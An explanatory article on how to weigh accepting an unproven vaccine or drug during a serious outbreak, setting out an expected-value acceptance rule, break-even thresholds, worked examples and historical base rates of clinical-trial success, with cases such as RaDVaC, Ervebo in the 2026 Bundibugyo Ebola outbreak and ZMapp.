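# Deciding whether to accept an unproven vaccine or treatment when the disease is a serious infection

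## The decision and the terms used to describe it

An unvalidated intervention is a vaccine or drug that no human trial has yet shown to work against the disease, even if researchers have evidence about its safety. People usually encounter these products during outbreaks, when an infection spreads faster than anyone can test a remedy. Doctors and governments often turned to them during the covid pandemic, and health workers in the Democratic Republic of the Congo face the same choice in the 2026 Ebola outbreak.

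In its simplest form, the decision involves one person, one dangerous infection and one unproven product. Someone who accepts the product risks its harms, including any not yet observed, in return for a chance of protection. Someone who refuses keeps the background risk, which is the harm they can expect from the disease without the product. This risk may be very small or close to even odds of dying. It is not zero, so refusing is also a gamble, though often one with better-known odds.

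The geneticist George Church reasoned this way about a home-made covid vaccine that he mixed and took himself. The economist Tabarrok (2021), in *Tabarrok on RADVAC, the DIY Vaccine*, quotes an article in which Church calls the vaccine extremely safe and adds, “I think we are at much bigger risk from covid”. Church was not a neutral judge, since a former student of his had designed the vaccine, and no trial supported his claim that it was extremely safe. His comparison also leaves out whether the vaccine works. Even if covid is far more dangerous than the vaccine, taking the vaccine can be a bad choice, because a product that does nothing leaves the whole covid risk in place and adds its own. The decision depends on how much of the background risk the product is likely to remove, compared with the harm it is likely to add, and a short formula can make that comparison exact.

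### Grades of validation

*Emergency use of unproven clinical interventions outside clinical trials* (Mastroleo, Upshur and colleagues, 2022), written for the World Health Organization (WHO), applies the word "unproven" to anything with too little evidence of safety or efficacy for regular use in a health system. Unproven products can differ greatly in how they have been tested, so it helps to ask what kind of testing a product has been through before deciding whether to take it.

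The lowest category is products that exist only as a design. Scientists have reasoned from what they know about the virus and about similar vaccines or drugs, and may have published their reasoning, but nobody has tested the product itself. Mastroleo and colleagues would not allow health services to use these products, even in an emergency. They ask for data supporting both safety and efficacy, at least from laboratory or animal studies.

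Animal testing is the next grade. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says in *Vaccine Development* that this preclinical work is meant to show how a vaccine works and whether it is likely to be safe and effective in people. Animal results can show only what is likely, because a monkey or a mouse may respond to the virus and to the product differently from a person. ZMapp, an antibody drug for Ebola, had reached this grade when doctors first gave it to patients in 2014.

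Human testing then has three phases, and for a vaccine normally only the last shows whether it prevents illness, which is what the person deciding most wants to know. In phase 1, researchers give the vaccine to 20 to 100 volunteers, generally healthy ones, and watch for adverse reactions as they increase the dose. In phase 2, they test it in hundreds of people of varying health and background (100 to 300, according to *How Vaccines are Developed and Approved for Use* from the CDC, the US public health agency), usually with a control group. They look for common short-term side effects and measure how strongly the immune system responds to each dose. In phase 3, they give the vaccine to thousands of people and compare how many fall ill in the vaccinated and control groups.

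An immune response is encouraging, but it is not the same as protection. WHO's *Ebola vaccines* (2026) reports that researchers have detected antibodies up to five years after vaccination with Ervebo, the licensed vaccine against the best-known Ebola virus, but that nobody knows whether the amount is enough to prevent infection. Since this is unknown even for a vaccine with a proven effect, a rise in antibodies in a phase 1 trial is only limited evidence that an unproven vaccine will protect people.

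Drugs go through the same phases, but most of the participants are patients. According to FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, phase 2 drug studies typically involve a few hundred patients and are too small to show whether the drug helps. Researchers design phase 3 studies, which involve 300 to 3,000 patients, to find that out.

So there is a third grade, in which a product has been through little more than early safety tests in people and often has no good evidence of benefit. The U.S. Congress's *Right to Try Act of 2017* (2018) already lets a patient with a life-threatening disease take a drug that has completed phase 1, provided that a doctor certifies that the patient has exhausted the approved treatments and cannot join a trial of the drug. The developer must also still be working towards approval.

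In the remaining grade, the product is already licensed, but for another disease. Doctors call this off-label use, a term that also covers a new dose or a new age group. Hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, was in this position when doctors began prescribing it for covid. Validating a product for one use does not validate it for another. Mastroleo and colleagues count aspirin for a headache and aspirin to prevent a heart attack as two interventions, even though the tablets contain the same material, because the purpose, the dose and the people taking it all differ.

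Much of the safety record carries over, at least where the dose and the recipients are similar, but evidence of efficacy may not carry over at all. In April 2020 WHO reviewed whether BCG, the tuberculosis vaccine, protected people against covid. It found three preprints, all of which compared countries and reported fewer covid cases where newborns routinely got BCG. The countries also differed in their demographics, how much they tested and how far the pandemic had advanced, and WHO concluded that it had no evidence of protection. BCG therefore had a long safety record but a weaker case for working against covid than many unlicensed candidates with good animal results. The grades roughly rank products by how much people know about their safety, but are a much poorer guide to the chance that a product works.

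None of them includes products that people already have reason to think are harmful. Some people drank chlorine dioxide, an industrial bleach, against covid, and Mastroleo and colleagues prohibit such use. A licensed product may still have undiscovered harms. The FDA keeps monitoring vaccines after approval because some adverse effects are too rare, or too slow to appear, for trials to detect.

### Prevention and treatment

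A healthy person considering a vaccine may never catch the infection, whereas a patient considering a treatment already has it. This difference affects the balance of risks and benefits more than almost anything else does.

Suppose a disease kills one in ten of the people who catch it, and a product kills one in a thousand of those who take it (both figures are invented). If a thousand patients take the product, it could save up to 100 lives and would kill one person. Now suppose a thousand healthy people take it, ten of whom would otherwise have caught the disease. One of those ten would have died, so even if the product worked perfectly, it would save one life and kill one person.

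The same fact helps explain why vaccine trials need so many people. Every participant in a drug trial is ill, so every participant provides evidence about whether the drug works. But if 1% of unvaccinated participants catch the infection during a vaccine trial, a control group of a thousand yields only about ten cases to compare with those in the vaccinated group.

For a preventive product, the window is the time during which it would be the best protection available, until something better arrives or the danger passes. Infection risk is the chance of catching the disease within that window. For someone already ill, this risk is 1.

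People who have just had contact with a patient fall between the two. Outbreak teams often offer them Ervebo, but WHO warns that some will already carry the virus without symptoms when they get the injection. Protection also takes 10 to 14 days to develop. The vaccine therefore comes too late to protect some recipients, and nobody can tell at the time which ones.

### Deciding for oneself and deciding for others

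An adult who decides alone can weigh the outcomes by their own values. People can reasonably differ on whether to accept a fair amount of unknown risk to avoid a known one. Earlier WHO guidance, which Mastroleo and colleagues quote, justifies emergency use partly by people's right to assess the risks and benefits for themselves.

A doctor has a narrower job, which Mastroleo and colleagues describe as using professional knowledge in the patient's best interests and being explicit about what is uncertain. In the 2026 outbreak, for instance, WHO wants anyone who receives Ervebo to be told clearly that the vaccine has been proven only against a different virus from the one now spreading.

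Parents decide for a child who cannot consent and whose values they have to guess. They also often have less evidence to go on. The FDA notes that developers of children's vaccines generally test them in adults before moving to children and infants, so at any given time there is likely to be less evidence for a six-year-old than for the child's mother.

Health authorities decide for whole populations, so they have to consider effects that one person can mostly ignore. Mastroleo and colleagues point out that wide use of a product makes it harder to run the trial that would show whether it works, which leaves everyone who falls ill later worse off. Wide use can also divert supplies, as when BCG doses meant for newborns go to adults worried about covid. In earlier advice on the 2026 outbreak, WHO feared that a general roll-out of Ervebo could give people a false sense of security and, if vaccinated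 people then fell ill, damage confidence in Ebola vaccination.

The false sense of security can also harm the recipient if it leads to carelessness, but that person can choose to stay careful. The loss of public confidence harms almost entirely other people. An authority can therefore have good reason to hold back a product that a person at high risk has good reason to want. WHO held Ervebo back mainly because it lacked evidence that the vaccine worked against the new virus, which matters to everyone. But its advice did not weigh the risks and benefits for an individual, such as an exposed nurse.

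### Measuring the risks

The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If an infection makes nine in ten people ill for one week and the tenth ill for twenty weeks, the expected loss is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 weeks. This is the average loss across a large group of people with the infection, although nobody is ill for exactly 2.9 weeks. Expected values make it possible to compare options whose outcomes are uncertain in different ways.

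Absolute risk is the chance that something happens to a person, and relative risk is one group's absolute risk divided by another's. If 2% of unvaccinated people fall ill over a winter and 1% of vaccinated people do, the relative risk is 0.5. The vaccine has cut the risk by half in relative terms and by one percentage point in absolute terms. Reports of vaccine trials usually give the relative figure, which sounds more impressive but also tends to vary less between settings. Deciding whether to accept the vaccine also requires the absolute figure, because it shows how many people benefit. If the disease were a hundred times rarer, the vaccine would still halve the risk, but it would spare one person in 10,000 instead of one in 100, and its side effects would be just as common.

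Case fatality is the share of diagnosed cases that end in death. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths in the Congolese outbreak by 2 December 2026, a case fatality of 49.5%. WHO calls this ratio crude because 3,512 people had recovered and the other 2,829 had no recorded outcome, so any deaths among them will raise it.

Infection fatality is the share of all infections that end in death, including undiagnosed ones. Case fatality is the share of diagnosed infections that do. Say a virus infects 1,000 people, doctors diagnose 200 of them, and 10 die. Case fatality is 5% and infection fatality is 1%. A healthy person with a 10% chance of catching this virus has a 0.1% chance of dying from it. Someone who multiplies the 10% by the case fatality instead gets 0.5%, which overstates both the danger of the disease and the possible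 benefit of an unproven vaccine by a factor of five. For a patient who already has a diagnosis, case fatality is the better starting point, adjusted somewhat for age and health.

### Two real cases

johnswentworth (2021), a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, reported in *Making Vaccine* how the author and a girlfriend had made and taken a covid vaccine from RaDVaC, an open-source design for self-experimenters. Others had taken it before them, Church included, but no trial had tested it, which puts it not far above a design on paper.

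The largest recorded outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, one of four related viruses that cause Ebola disease in people, began in 2026, when no vaccine against it was licensed. Ervebo, which is licensed against another of the four viruses, was available. *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (Epicentre, 2026) reports that by the end of November researchers were testing both Ervebo and a vaccine designed for Bundibugyo among patients' contacts.

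## Setting up the comparison

### The acceptance rule

The comparison uses five quantities. The first is the infection risk, q. The loss if infected, L, is the expected harm of an infection, measured here mainly by the chance of death. The chance of working, s, is the probability that the product has any real effect against the disease. Its efficacy if it works, e, is the share of the loss it prevents. The product's expected harm, H, is the sum of its possible harms, each multiplied by its probability.

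Someone who refuses has an expected loss of q × L, which is the background risk. Someone who accepts faces the same infection, but with probability s the product works and the loss falls to q × L × (1 − e). With probability 1 − s it does nothing and the loss stays at q × L. The average of these two is q × L × (1 − s × e). The person who accepts also bears H, along with any other costs (the price, a day in bed, a lost chance to join a trial), written here as C. The two expected losses are therefore:

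Refusing: q × L

Accepting: q × L × (1 − s × e) + H + C

Subtracting the second from the first leaves q × s × e × L − H − C, and accepting is the better choice when this is positive:

q × s × e × L > H + C

Every term has to be in the same unit, such as deaths per million people. The four quantities on the left are multiplied together, so halving any one of them halves the benefit. H is not multiplied by anything, because a person who takes the product risks its side effects whether or not they ever encounter the infection.

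*An evidence based approach to individualising treatment* (Glasziou, 1995) uses the same rule for proven treatments, where s is 1: net benefit equals the patient's risk times the relative reduction in risk, minus the harm. The benefit grows with the patient's risk while the harm stays roughly fixed, so a treatment that helps people on average can be a bad choice for those at low risk. Warfarin, a blood thinner, cuts strokes by about 73% in people with a common heart rhythm disorder, but it can also cause fatal bleeding in the brain. Glasziou estimated that about a quarter of the patients in one strongly positive trial had a stroke risk so low that the drug clearly gave them no net benefit.

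The rule assumes that e is the same at every level of risk, which is not always true. Glasziou cites a pooled analysis of 13 trials of drugs meant to prevent dangerous heart rhythms after a heart attack. The drugs raised the death rate among low-risk patients and lowered it among those with more than a 15% chance of dying within the year, probably because they also caused some dangerous rhythms. The rule works for such a product only if the deaths it causes are counted in H instead of subtracted from e.

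### Two invented examples

Suppose a product has a 30% chance of working and would prevent 80% of deaths if it did, so s = 0.3 and e = 0.8. On average it removes 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of the background risk.

The low-risk example is a healthy adult with a 5% chance of infection during the window and a 0.2% chance of dying if infected. Among a million such people, 50,000 would catch the disease and 100 would die. The product would prevent 24 of those deaths on average.

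The high-risk example is a nurse in an outbreak of a much deadlier disease. The nurse has a 30% chance of infection and a 40% chance of dying if infected. Among a million such nurses, 300,000 would be infected and 120,000 would die, and the product would avert 28,800 deaths on average.

Suppose that the product kills one in 10,000 of the people who take it, or 100 per million, and has no other downsides. The healthy adult should refuse, because 76 more of every million such adults would die if they accepted than if they refused. The nurse should accept, because doing so would save a net 28,700 lives per million nurses. The product and the evidence for it are the same in both cases. The only difference is the background risk, which is 1,200 times higher for the nurse.

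The figure of 24 deaths averted is an average of two possibilities. Giving the product to a million low-risk people averts 80 deaths if it works and none if it does not. Since 80 is still less than 100, the healthy adult should refuse the product even with proof that it works.

People rarely know all five quantities well, so it is often more useful to solve the rule for the one they are least sure of. This gives the break-even value, at which accepting and refusing are equally good. The table shows each quantity's break-even value when the others stay as they are in the examples.

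| Quantity | Break-even formula | Low-risk example | High-risk example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm, H | q × s × e × L | 24 per million (1 in 42,000) | 28,800 per million (1 in 35) |
| Chance of working, s | H / (q × e × L) | 125% (impossible) | 0.1% |
| Efficacy if it works, e | H / (q × s × L) | 333% (impossible) | 0.3% |
| Infection risk, q | H / (s × e × L) | 21% | 0.1% |
| Loss if infected, L | H / (q × s × e) | 0.83% | 0.14% |

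If there are other costs, C comes off the first formula and is added to H in the rest.

Accepting is reasonable for the nurse if the product's chance of working is above 0.1%, so the nurse does not need to know whether it is 3% or 30%. Most products with any serious evidence behind them would meet that threshold. For the healthy adult, accepting would not be reasonable even if the product were certain to work. It would be more useful for the adult to check the other figures, because accepting would become reasonable if the infection risk were above 21%, or if the product killed fewer than one person in 42,000.

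### Estimating the infection risk

The simplest estimate of q is the local rate of new infections multiplied by the length of the window. *AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine* (European Medicines Agency, 2021) compares the vaccine's benefits with the risk of a rare blood-clotting disorder, which it caused in about one recipient in 100,000. The agency used monthly infection rates of 55, 401 and 886 per 100,000 people from the European epidemic. Over its four-month window, these rates give a q of about 0.2%, 1.6% and 3.5%. The same person could therefore have had sixteen times as much to gain from the vaccine in January 2021 as in September 2020, with the same risk of a clot.

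Multiplying the weekly risk by the number of weeks overstates the total when the risk is large, because people who have already caught the disease are no longer at risk of a first infection. At 2% a week, the risk over 20 weeks is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, rather than the 40% that multiplication gives.

The window starts only when the product begins to protect, which may be a week or two after the injection. A longer window increases the benefit but usually does not change the harm, because the person takes the product only once.

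The suspension of Ixchiq, a live vaccine against the mosquito-borne disease chikungunya, illustrates this comparison. *Suspension of Biologics License 1909*, an FDA memorandum by Prasad from August 2025, gives the agency's estimates for travellers to an outbreak like that year's on the island of La Réunion. Among travellers aged 12 to 64, 100,000 doses would prevent an estimated 7 hospital admissions if they stayed up to four weeks and 41 if they stayed six months, but would cause 485 serious adverse events in either case. Among travellers aged 65 and over, the same number of doses would prevent 37 admissions for the shorter stay and 220 for the longer one, and would cause 250 serious adverse events.

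These estimates favoured refusing in all four cases, but the result depends heavily on H. The reported rates of serious events were much lower, at about 21 per 100,000 doses in recipients under 65 and 136 in older ones. With those rates, a six-month stay would favour vaccination in both age groups. Reporting systems usually miss cases, so the true rates were probably higher. The FDA's estimates assumed an efficacy of 97%, which no trial had directly shown, and the agency found net harm in most scenarios when it assumed a lower efficacy. The European Medicines Agency had decided the month before to lift its own restriction on vaccinating people over 65.

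One person's exposure can be very different from the local average. To account for this, Meltzer (2003) split q into parts in *Risks and Benefits of Preexposure and Postexposure Smallpox Vaccination*. The United States was then considering vaccination as a precaution against a terrorist attack with smallpox. Meltzer multiplied the chance of an attack by the chance of meeting an infectious person if an attack occurred, and then by the chance of catching smallpox from that person. The vaccine was proven, and Meltzer put the risk of a serious reaction at one in 100,000.

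Meltzer assumed that an attack would infect 1,000 people before anyone noticed it. Under that assumption, an ordinary American should refuse the vaccine even if the chance of an attack was one in ten. A health worker with a one in 100 chance of meeting a patient should accept it if the chance of an attack was above roughly one in 1,000. An investigator whose job was to seek out suspected cases, and who had a 40% chance of contact, should accept it even if the chance of an attack was one in 16,000.

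Meltzer's window ended when the authorities detected the attack, because they would then isolate patients and vaccinate their contacts. People who had definitely been exposed to smallpox should accept vaccination unless efficacy and the chance of transmission were both below 1% and the risk of a serious reaction was above one in 5,000.

For some diseases, official estimates of the risk exist. Staples and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Yellow Fever*, a chapter of the CDC's handbook on travel medicine, put an unvaccinated traveller's risk during two weeks in West Africa at 50 per 100,000 for illness and 10 per 100,000 for death. Both figures are a tenth as high for South America. They warn that the estimates come from local residents, often in the peak season, and may not fit a traveller who avoids mosquito bites, spends less time outdoors or goes at another time of year. An unvaccinated visitor could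 also be at risk where no cases are reported, because most residents may be immune or the authorities may be failing to detect cases.

### Estimating the loss if infected

The starting point for L is the fatality rate among people of the same age and health, measured per diagnosed case or per infection, whichever q is based on. In the West African figures for yellow fever, one in five people who fall ill dies, but most infections cause few or no symptoms, so the risk of death per infection is much lower.

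The yellow fever death risk of 10 per 100,000 is already q × L, so the benefit of an unproven product to a traveller is that figure multiplied by s × e. Multiplying by the risk of infection as well would count that risk twice.

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) shows how misleading this double counting can be. It uses a trial of rivaroxaban, another blood thinner, in people who had already had a blood clot. In the placebo group, 7.1% had another clot. The drug cut that risk by about 81% but raised the risk of bleeding by 4.8 percentage points. If a clot and a bleed are equally bad, the drug is worth taking when the risk of another clot is above 0.048 / 0.812, or 5.9%. Counting the 7.1% a second time gives a threshold of 83%, which hardly any patient would reach.

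Infections can also cause lasting illness, which for some infections accounts for more of the total harm than death does. A person can include lasting illness in L by deciding how bad it would be compared with death. Suppose 2% of infections cause a lasting illness that the person considers a tenth as bad as dying. This adds 0.2 percentage points to L, doubling it in the low-risk example. The person has to rate the product's side effects on the same scale, or the comparison will be biased towards one choice.

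These judgements can greatly change the answer. Glasziou treated four strokes as equivalent to one death, based on measurements of quality of life after a stroke. Meltzer first counted a case of smallpox as equal to one serious vaccine reaction, then as equal to 35. With the second weighting, vaccination became reasonable for an ordinary American once the chance of an attack approached one in ten. In the studies that Djulbegovic and colleagues cite, most patients thought a bleed was about three quarters as bad as a clot, but some would have accepted 22 extra bleeds to avoid one clot. For those patients, the threshold for taking rivaroxaban falls from 5.9% to 0.3%.

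Both q and L should also reflect the protection the person already has or could easily get. Past infection may have left some immunity. Masks, mosquito nets and staying at home reduce q, and an effective treatment reduces L. If doctors can already save half the people who would otherwise die, L halves, and so does the benefit of an unproven vaccine.

### The treatment threshold in medicine

Doctors have a closely related rule for patients who may or may not have a disease when no further test is available. Pauker and Kassirer proposed it in 1975. They called the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease B, and the net harm of treating someone who does not have it H. At a probability p of disease, treatment brings an average benefit of p × B and an average harm of (1 − p) × H. These are equal when

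p = H / (B + H) = 1 / (1 + B/H)

and above that probability the doctor should treat. If treatment does nine times as much good to the sick as harm to the healthy, the threshold is 10%.

The same formula covers a vaccine if "has the disease" becomes "will be infected during the window". A person who will be infected gains s × e × L but also bears the vaccine's harm, H, so B is s × e × L − H. A person who will not be infected bears only H. Adding B and H gives s × e × L, so the threshold is H / (s × e × L), which is the break-even value of q. In the low-risk example, s × e × L is 480 per million and H is 100 per million. B is therefore 380 per million, B/H is 3.8, and the threshold is 1/4.8, or 21%, as in the table.

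The two rules agree as long as the product is equally harmful to people who will be infected and people who will not. Disease enhancement, in which a vaccine makes a later infection worse, breaks this condition because it harms only people who are later infected. That harm must therefore be subtracted from B.

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer extended the rule to cases where a test is available by replacing the single threshold with two. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat straight away above the upper one, and test only between them, because the result can change the decision only in that range.

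*How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) examined whether doctors follow such thresholds. Its 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, received descriptions of a patient with a 50% chance of a blood clot in the lung. As the rule predicts, more of them chose to treat when the benefit of treatment was larger relative to the harm: 16 did when the two were equal, 40 when the benefit was three times the harm, and all 41 when it was ten times the harm.

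The survey also found that many physicians departed from the rule even after being told the threshold, but this evidence is weaker than it seems. When benefit and harm are equal, the threshold is 50%, which was also the patient's chance of having a clot. Treating and not treating were therefore equally good in that case, yet the survey counted the 25 physicians who did not treat as breaking the rule. A model that combined calculation with the physicians' regret fitted their choices better, but it had the advantage of using each physician's own ratings of regret.

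The evidence of a gap is clearer for tuberculosis. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, reviewed five studies of when doctors treat suspected cases that tests have not confirmed. Calculations favoured treatment once the chance of disease reached around 2% to 3%, but most physicians said they would not treat a patient whose chance was below 20% to 50%. Thresholds calculated from doctors' own estimates of the benefits and harms were much the same as those calculated from figures in the literature, so the gap seems to arise when doctors combine the estimates in their heads.

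Regret may explain part of it. Many doctors feel worse about a death their treatment caused than about one they failed to prevent, which could be a considered value rather than a mistake. But when researchers in Rwanda added cost and regret to the calculation, the threshold rose only from 2.8% to 11.9%, while the doctors' intuitive threshold was 52.5%. Doctors may also misjudge the effect of a lower threshold. Some fear that halving it would double the number of patients they treat, many of them without the disease (Van den Ende, Moreira and Bisoffi, 2010, *Why Are Clinicians Reluctant to Apply Threshold Theory?*).

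Doctors seem to lower their thresholds for treatment when delay is dangerous. De Rooij and colleagues describe a South African study that presented doctors with hypothetical patients who had HIV. The threshold for treating suspected tuberculosis of the lungs was about 80% for a stable patient in hospital and 3.4% for an unstable one. So although a doctor's reluctance to offer an unproven product is some evidence about its risks, it may also reflect a habit of demanding near-certainty when the patient does not look ill.

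### Common errors

A common error is to compare the product's harm with the fatality of the disease and leave out q. In the low-risk example, this comparison makes the product look twenty times safer than the disease, although it kills more people than it saves. Smallpox is a more extreme case. It may kill 30% of unvaccinated patients, while the vaccine kills about one recipient in a million. In a late 2002 telephone survey cited by Meltzer, 61% of Americans said they would accept the vaccine as a precaution, although most of them would have had almost no chance of meeting a patient before the authorities detected an attack.

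Another mistake is to leave out H because nobody has yet reported a serious harm. In the low-risk example, a fatal reaction in one recipient in 42,000 is enough to cancel the benefit, and a safety trial with a few hundred volunteers would almost certainly miss it. The estimate of H has to come from other evidence, such as the record of similar products, and H is very unlikely to be zero. Very sick patients also have something to lose, although they are sometimes told otherwise. Even when a disease kills 40% of the people it infects, 60% would survive without the product, and the product could kill some of them.

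People also compare the product with having no protection at all, even when a proven one is only weeks away. If the 5% infection risk in the low-risk example is spread evenly over 20 weeks, and the person can get a proven vaccine in four, then q is 1% and the unproven product averts 4.8 deaths per million instead of 24. If it also takes two weeks to start working, it averts 2.4. Its harm stays the same. The nurse's risk over four weeks would be about 7%, and the product would still avert more than 6,000 deaths per million, so waiting for the proven vaccine is not always the better choice, even when the wait is short.

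The same problem affects estimates for licensed vaccines. Gonzalez Dorta, Verbeeck and colleagues (2025), in *Utilising the Benefit Risk Assessment of Vaccines (BRAVE) toolkit*, calculated that AstraZeneca's covid vaccine prevented 261 deaths per 100,000 doses in Europe up to the end of 2021. They assumed that uptake of other vaccines would have been the same without it. The benefit of accepting it was much smaller for someone who could have had a different vaccine the following week. The comparison therefore depends on how soon a person can get the alternative. If a licensed vaccine has a six-month queue, someone who waits for it goes six months without its protection.

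The last error is to ignore changes in behaviour. Someone who feels protected may go out more, drop other precautions or agree to riskier work. If their exposure rises by a factor k, their expected loss from the disease becomes k × q × L × (1 − s × e). This equals the original q × L when

k = 1 / (1 − s × e)

With s = 0.3 and e = 0.8, k is 1 / 0.76, or about 1.32. A 32% increase in exposure therefore cancels the average benefit, even before counting the product's own harm. For the healthy adult, that is a rise in infection risk from 5% to 6.6%, which could result from a few more evenings a month in crowded rooms.

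The mistake is easy to make because a person who believes the product works will allow themselves much more exposure than this. If it were certain to work, s would be 1 and k would be 5, so they could multiply their exposure by five and be no worse off. But with only a 30% chance that it works, five times the exposure would leave them with 3.8 times their original risk on average. Someone who expects to see more people after taking the product should use the higher exposure when calculating the expected loss from accepting, and can then count the value they place on the extra contact as a benefit.

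## Estimating the chance that it works

In both invented examples, the product had a 30% chance of working. Nobody can measure that chance for a real product before a trial, but a person can estimate it by finding out how often similar products have succeeded and then adjusting for what researchers know about this one. It is better to start with the past success rate because nearly every product that reaches human trials comes with a convincing explanation of why it should work, and most fail anyway.

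### Base rates

A base rate is how often something happens in a group of similar cases. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, calculated base rates for new medicines from two commercial databases covering 185,994 trials from 2000 to October 2015. They traced each programme, meaning one product aimed at one disease, from phase 1 and counted how many ended in approval. Among company-sponsored programmes, 33.4% of those for vaccines and 25.2% of those for infectious disease drugs were approved.

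In *Estimating Probabilities of Success of Vaccine and Other Anti-Infective Therapeutic Development Programs*, Lo, Siah and Wong (2020) extended the data to January 2020 and looked only at infections. They counted a programme as a success if any country approved the product. The table shows how often programmes won approval after reaching each phase.

| Programmes | Number followed from phase 1 | Approved, from phase 1 | Approved, from phase 2 | Approved, from phase 3 |
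|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines, company involved | 1,552 | 39.6% | 45.9% | 80.1% |
| Drugs, company involved | 3,133 | 16.3% | 23.2% | 51.1% |
| Vaccines, no company | 577 | 6.8% | 11.1% | 39.8% |
| Drugs, no company | 2,351 | 8.2% | 12.2% | 30.0% |

Someone offered a company's vaccine that has reached phase 2 could therefore start by estimating a 46% or so chance that it works, or about 23% for a company's drug at that stage.

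These figures are only approximate. The databases have gaps, so when a product has records for phases 1 and 3 but not for phase 2, the researchers assume it passed phase 2. They treat a programme as abandoned if nothing follows within one to two and a half years, depending on the phase. Earlier studies estimated the success rate of each phase separately and multiplied the results. On the same data for all diseases, Wong and colleagues got 13.8% by tracing each programme through the phases and 6.9% by multiplying. Even with tracing, the rate for infectious-disease drugs fell from 25.2% in the first study to 16.3% in the second, a much larger change than chance would explain. A base rate from this literature could easily be wrong by a factor of one and a half or two.

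*Data-Driven Vaccine Clinical Trial Design Features and Associated Progress Patterns* (2026) covers 1,618 vaccine trials from 2012 to 2022, of which 579 (35.8%) led to a documented next stage. That percentage is the share of individual trials that moved forward one stage, not the chance that a vaccine will be approved.

### Approval and working are different things

The chance that a product works, s, can be higher than the approval rate because some products that work are not approved. Some have bad side effects, and others lose their funding, which Lo and colleagues suggest is one reason drugs for several neglected diseases stalled after phase 1. An outbreak can also end before a trial has enrolled enough patients. Researchers testing the antibody drug ZMapp in West Africa planned to enrol 200 Ebola patients but had enrolled only 72 when the epidemic stopped, according to NEJM Journal Watch,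 a digest of research for doctors. Approval also takes time. Lo and colleagues found no approved Ebola drug in their data, which end in January 2020, although a trial published two months earlier had shown that two Ebola drugs saved lives.

It can also be lower, most obviously for a product that has never been in a human trial. Laboratories drop most candidates before phase 1, and the published rates exclude those candidates. Wong and colleagues mention this when they explain why their 13.8% is so far above the 1% to 3% commonly quoted in the industry. If the informal figure is about right, a candidate entering phase 1 is about 5 to 14 times as likely to succeed as one at the design stage. That gap reflects toxicity, manufacturing trouble and lack of funds as well as failure to work, so s should be much lower for a design-stage candidate, but not by the full gap.

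The table's gap between programmes with and without a company probably exaggerates how much a company's involvement improves a product's chances. Lo and colleagues put a programme in the company group if a company took part at any stage. A university vaccine that does well in phase 2 is likely to attract a company, and any later success then counts as a company success.

### Choosing the comparison group

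The estimated chance of success depends on which products are counted as similar, a group that statisticians call the reference class. For a company's Ebola vaccine entering phase 1 before 2020, the success rate was 39.6% based on all company vaccines, 18.2% based on Ebola vaccines, and 14.3% based on vaccines for Ebola or the closely related Marburg virus. The narrower classes are more relevant, but the Ebola figure comes from two successes in eleven programmes, and one more success would have raised it to 27%.

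A simple way to combine the broad class with a disease's own record is to count the broad class as a small number of extra programmes. Suppose the 40% rate for all company vaccines counts as ten programmes with four successes. Adding the Ebola record gives six successes in 21, or 29%. For coronaviruses, where Lo and colleagues found three finished company programmes and no approvals, the result is four in 13, or 31%. For HIV, where 144 company programmes had all failed, it is four in 154, or under 3%. The choice of ten is a matter of judgement, but with any sensible number, three failures lower the estimate for the next attempt only a little, while 144 lower it a lot. Several covid vaccines won approval within about a year of the coronavirus count.

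The average for the broad class can be misleading in both directions. Repeated attempts at a vaccine for HIV, a very difficult virus, lower it, and without them the rate for company vaccines would be about 44%. Easier cases raise it. Respiratory infections and hepatitis B account for 46% of the company programmes, and many of these vaccines could follow a design that already worked. Lo and colleagues note that developers often skip phase 1 when they put a different virus into a familiar vaccine base. Only 12 of the 27 disease categories had any approved vaccine from these programmes, so the estimate for a first vaccine against a new disease should start below the average. New technology may justify a higher estimate, since the data end before regulators had approved any mRNA vaccine, but people have also made that argument for technologies that failed.

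Some products are offered in an epidemic because they had the best evidence, and others because they were cheap and already available. The approval rate for carefully chosen candidates overestimates the chance that products chosen for price and availability will work.

### Evidence that can change the estimate

The closer a test comes to showing that infected people recover or that exposed people stay well, the more its result should change the estimate.

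Computer design is the weakest evidence. Software can predict which fragments of a virus the immune system will recognise, or which drug will fit a viral protein. But a product can be useless even if the prediction is correct, for instance because antibodies against a loose fragment do not recognise it when it is folded into the virus. Designers also discard the candidates that their software rejects, so almost every designed product has passed this test, and a pass does little to show which products will work.

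Antibody binding is somewhat better evidence that a vaccine works. Researchers check whether antibodies produced after vaccination attach to the virus, or to a piece of it. But an antibody can attach to a virus without stopping it from entering cells. In a neutralisation test, researchers mix the antibodies with the virus and then try to infect cells in a dish, to see whether the antibodies stop it. Researchers can test a drug similarly by adding it to infected cells.

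Lab results can mislead because cells in a dish can be given doses that a person could not tolerate. Chloroquine, a close relative of hydroxychloroquine, blocked the covid virus in cells. This took a higher concentration than had been found free in the blood of people taking chloroquine for malaria, though researchers expected hydroxychloroquine to reach useful levels in the lungs (Horby, Mafham and colleagues, 2020). A treatment can also fail in a patient because it is given too late. An antibody that would have stopped an infection on the first day may do nothing once the virus has spread and the patient's own inflammation is causing the damage.

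In an animal challenge study, researchers give animals the product, infect them on purpose (before or after) and compare them with untreated animals. This tests the whole chain of events in a living body. NEJM Journal Watch reports that researchers infected 21 monkeys with Ebola and gave 18 of them the drug ZMapp, starting three to five days later. All 18 survived, and the three untreated monkeys died. *Reversion of advanced Ebola virus disease in nonhuman primates with ZMapp* (2014) reports that many of the animals already had a high fever and virus in their blood when treatment began. But four years later, half of the Congolese patients who received ZMapp died.

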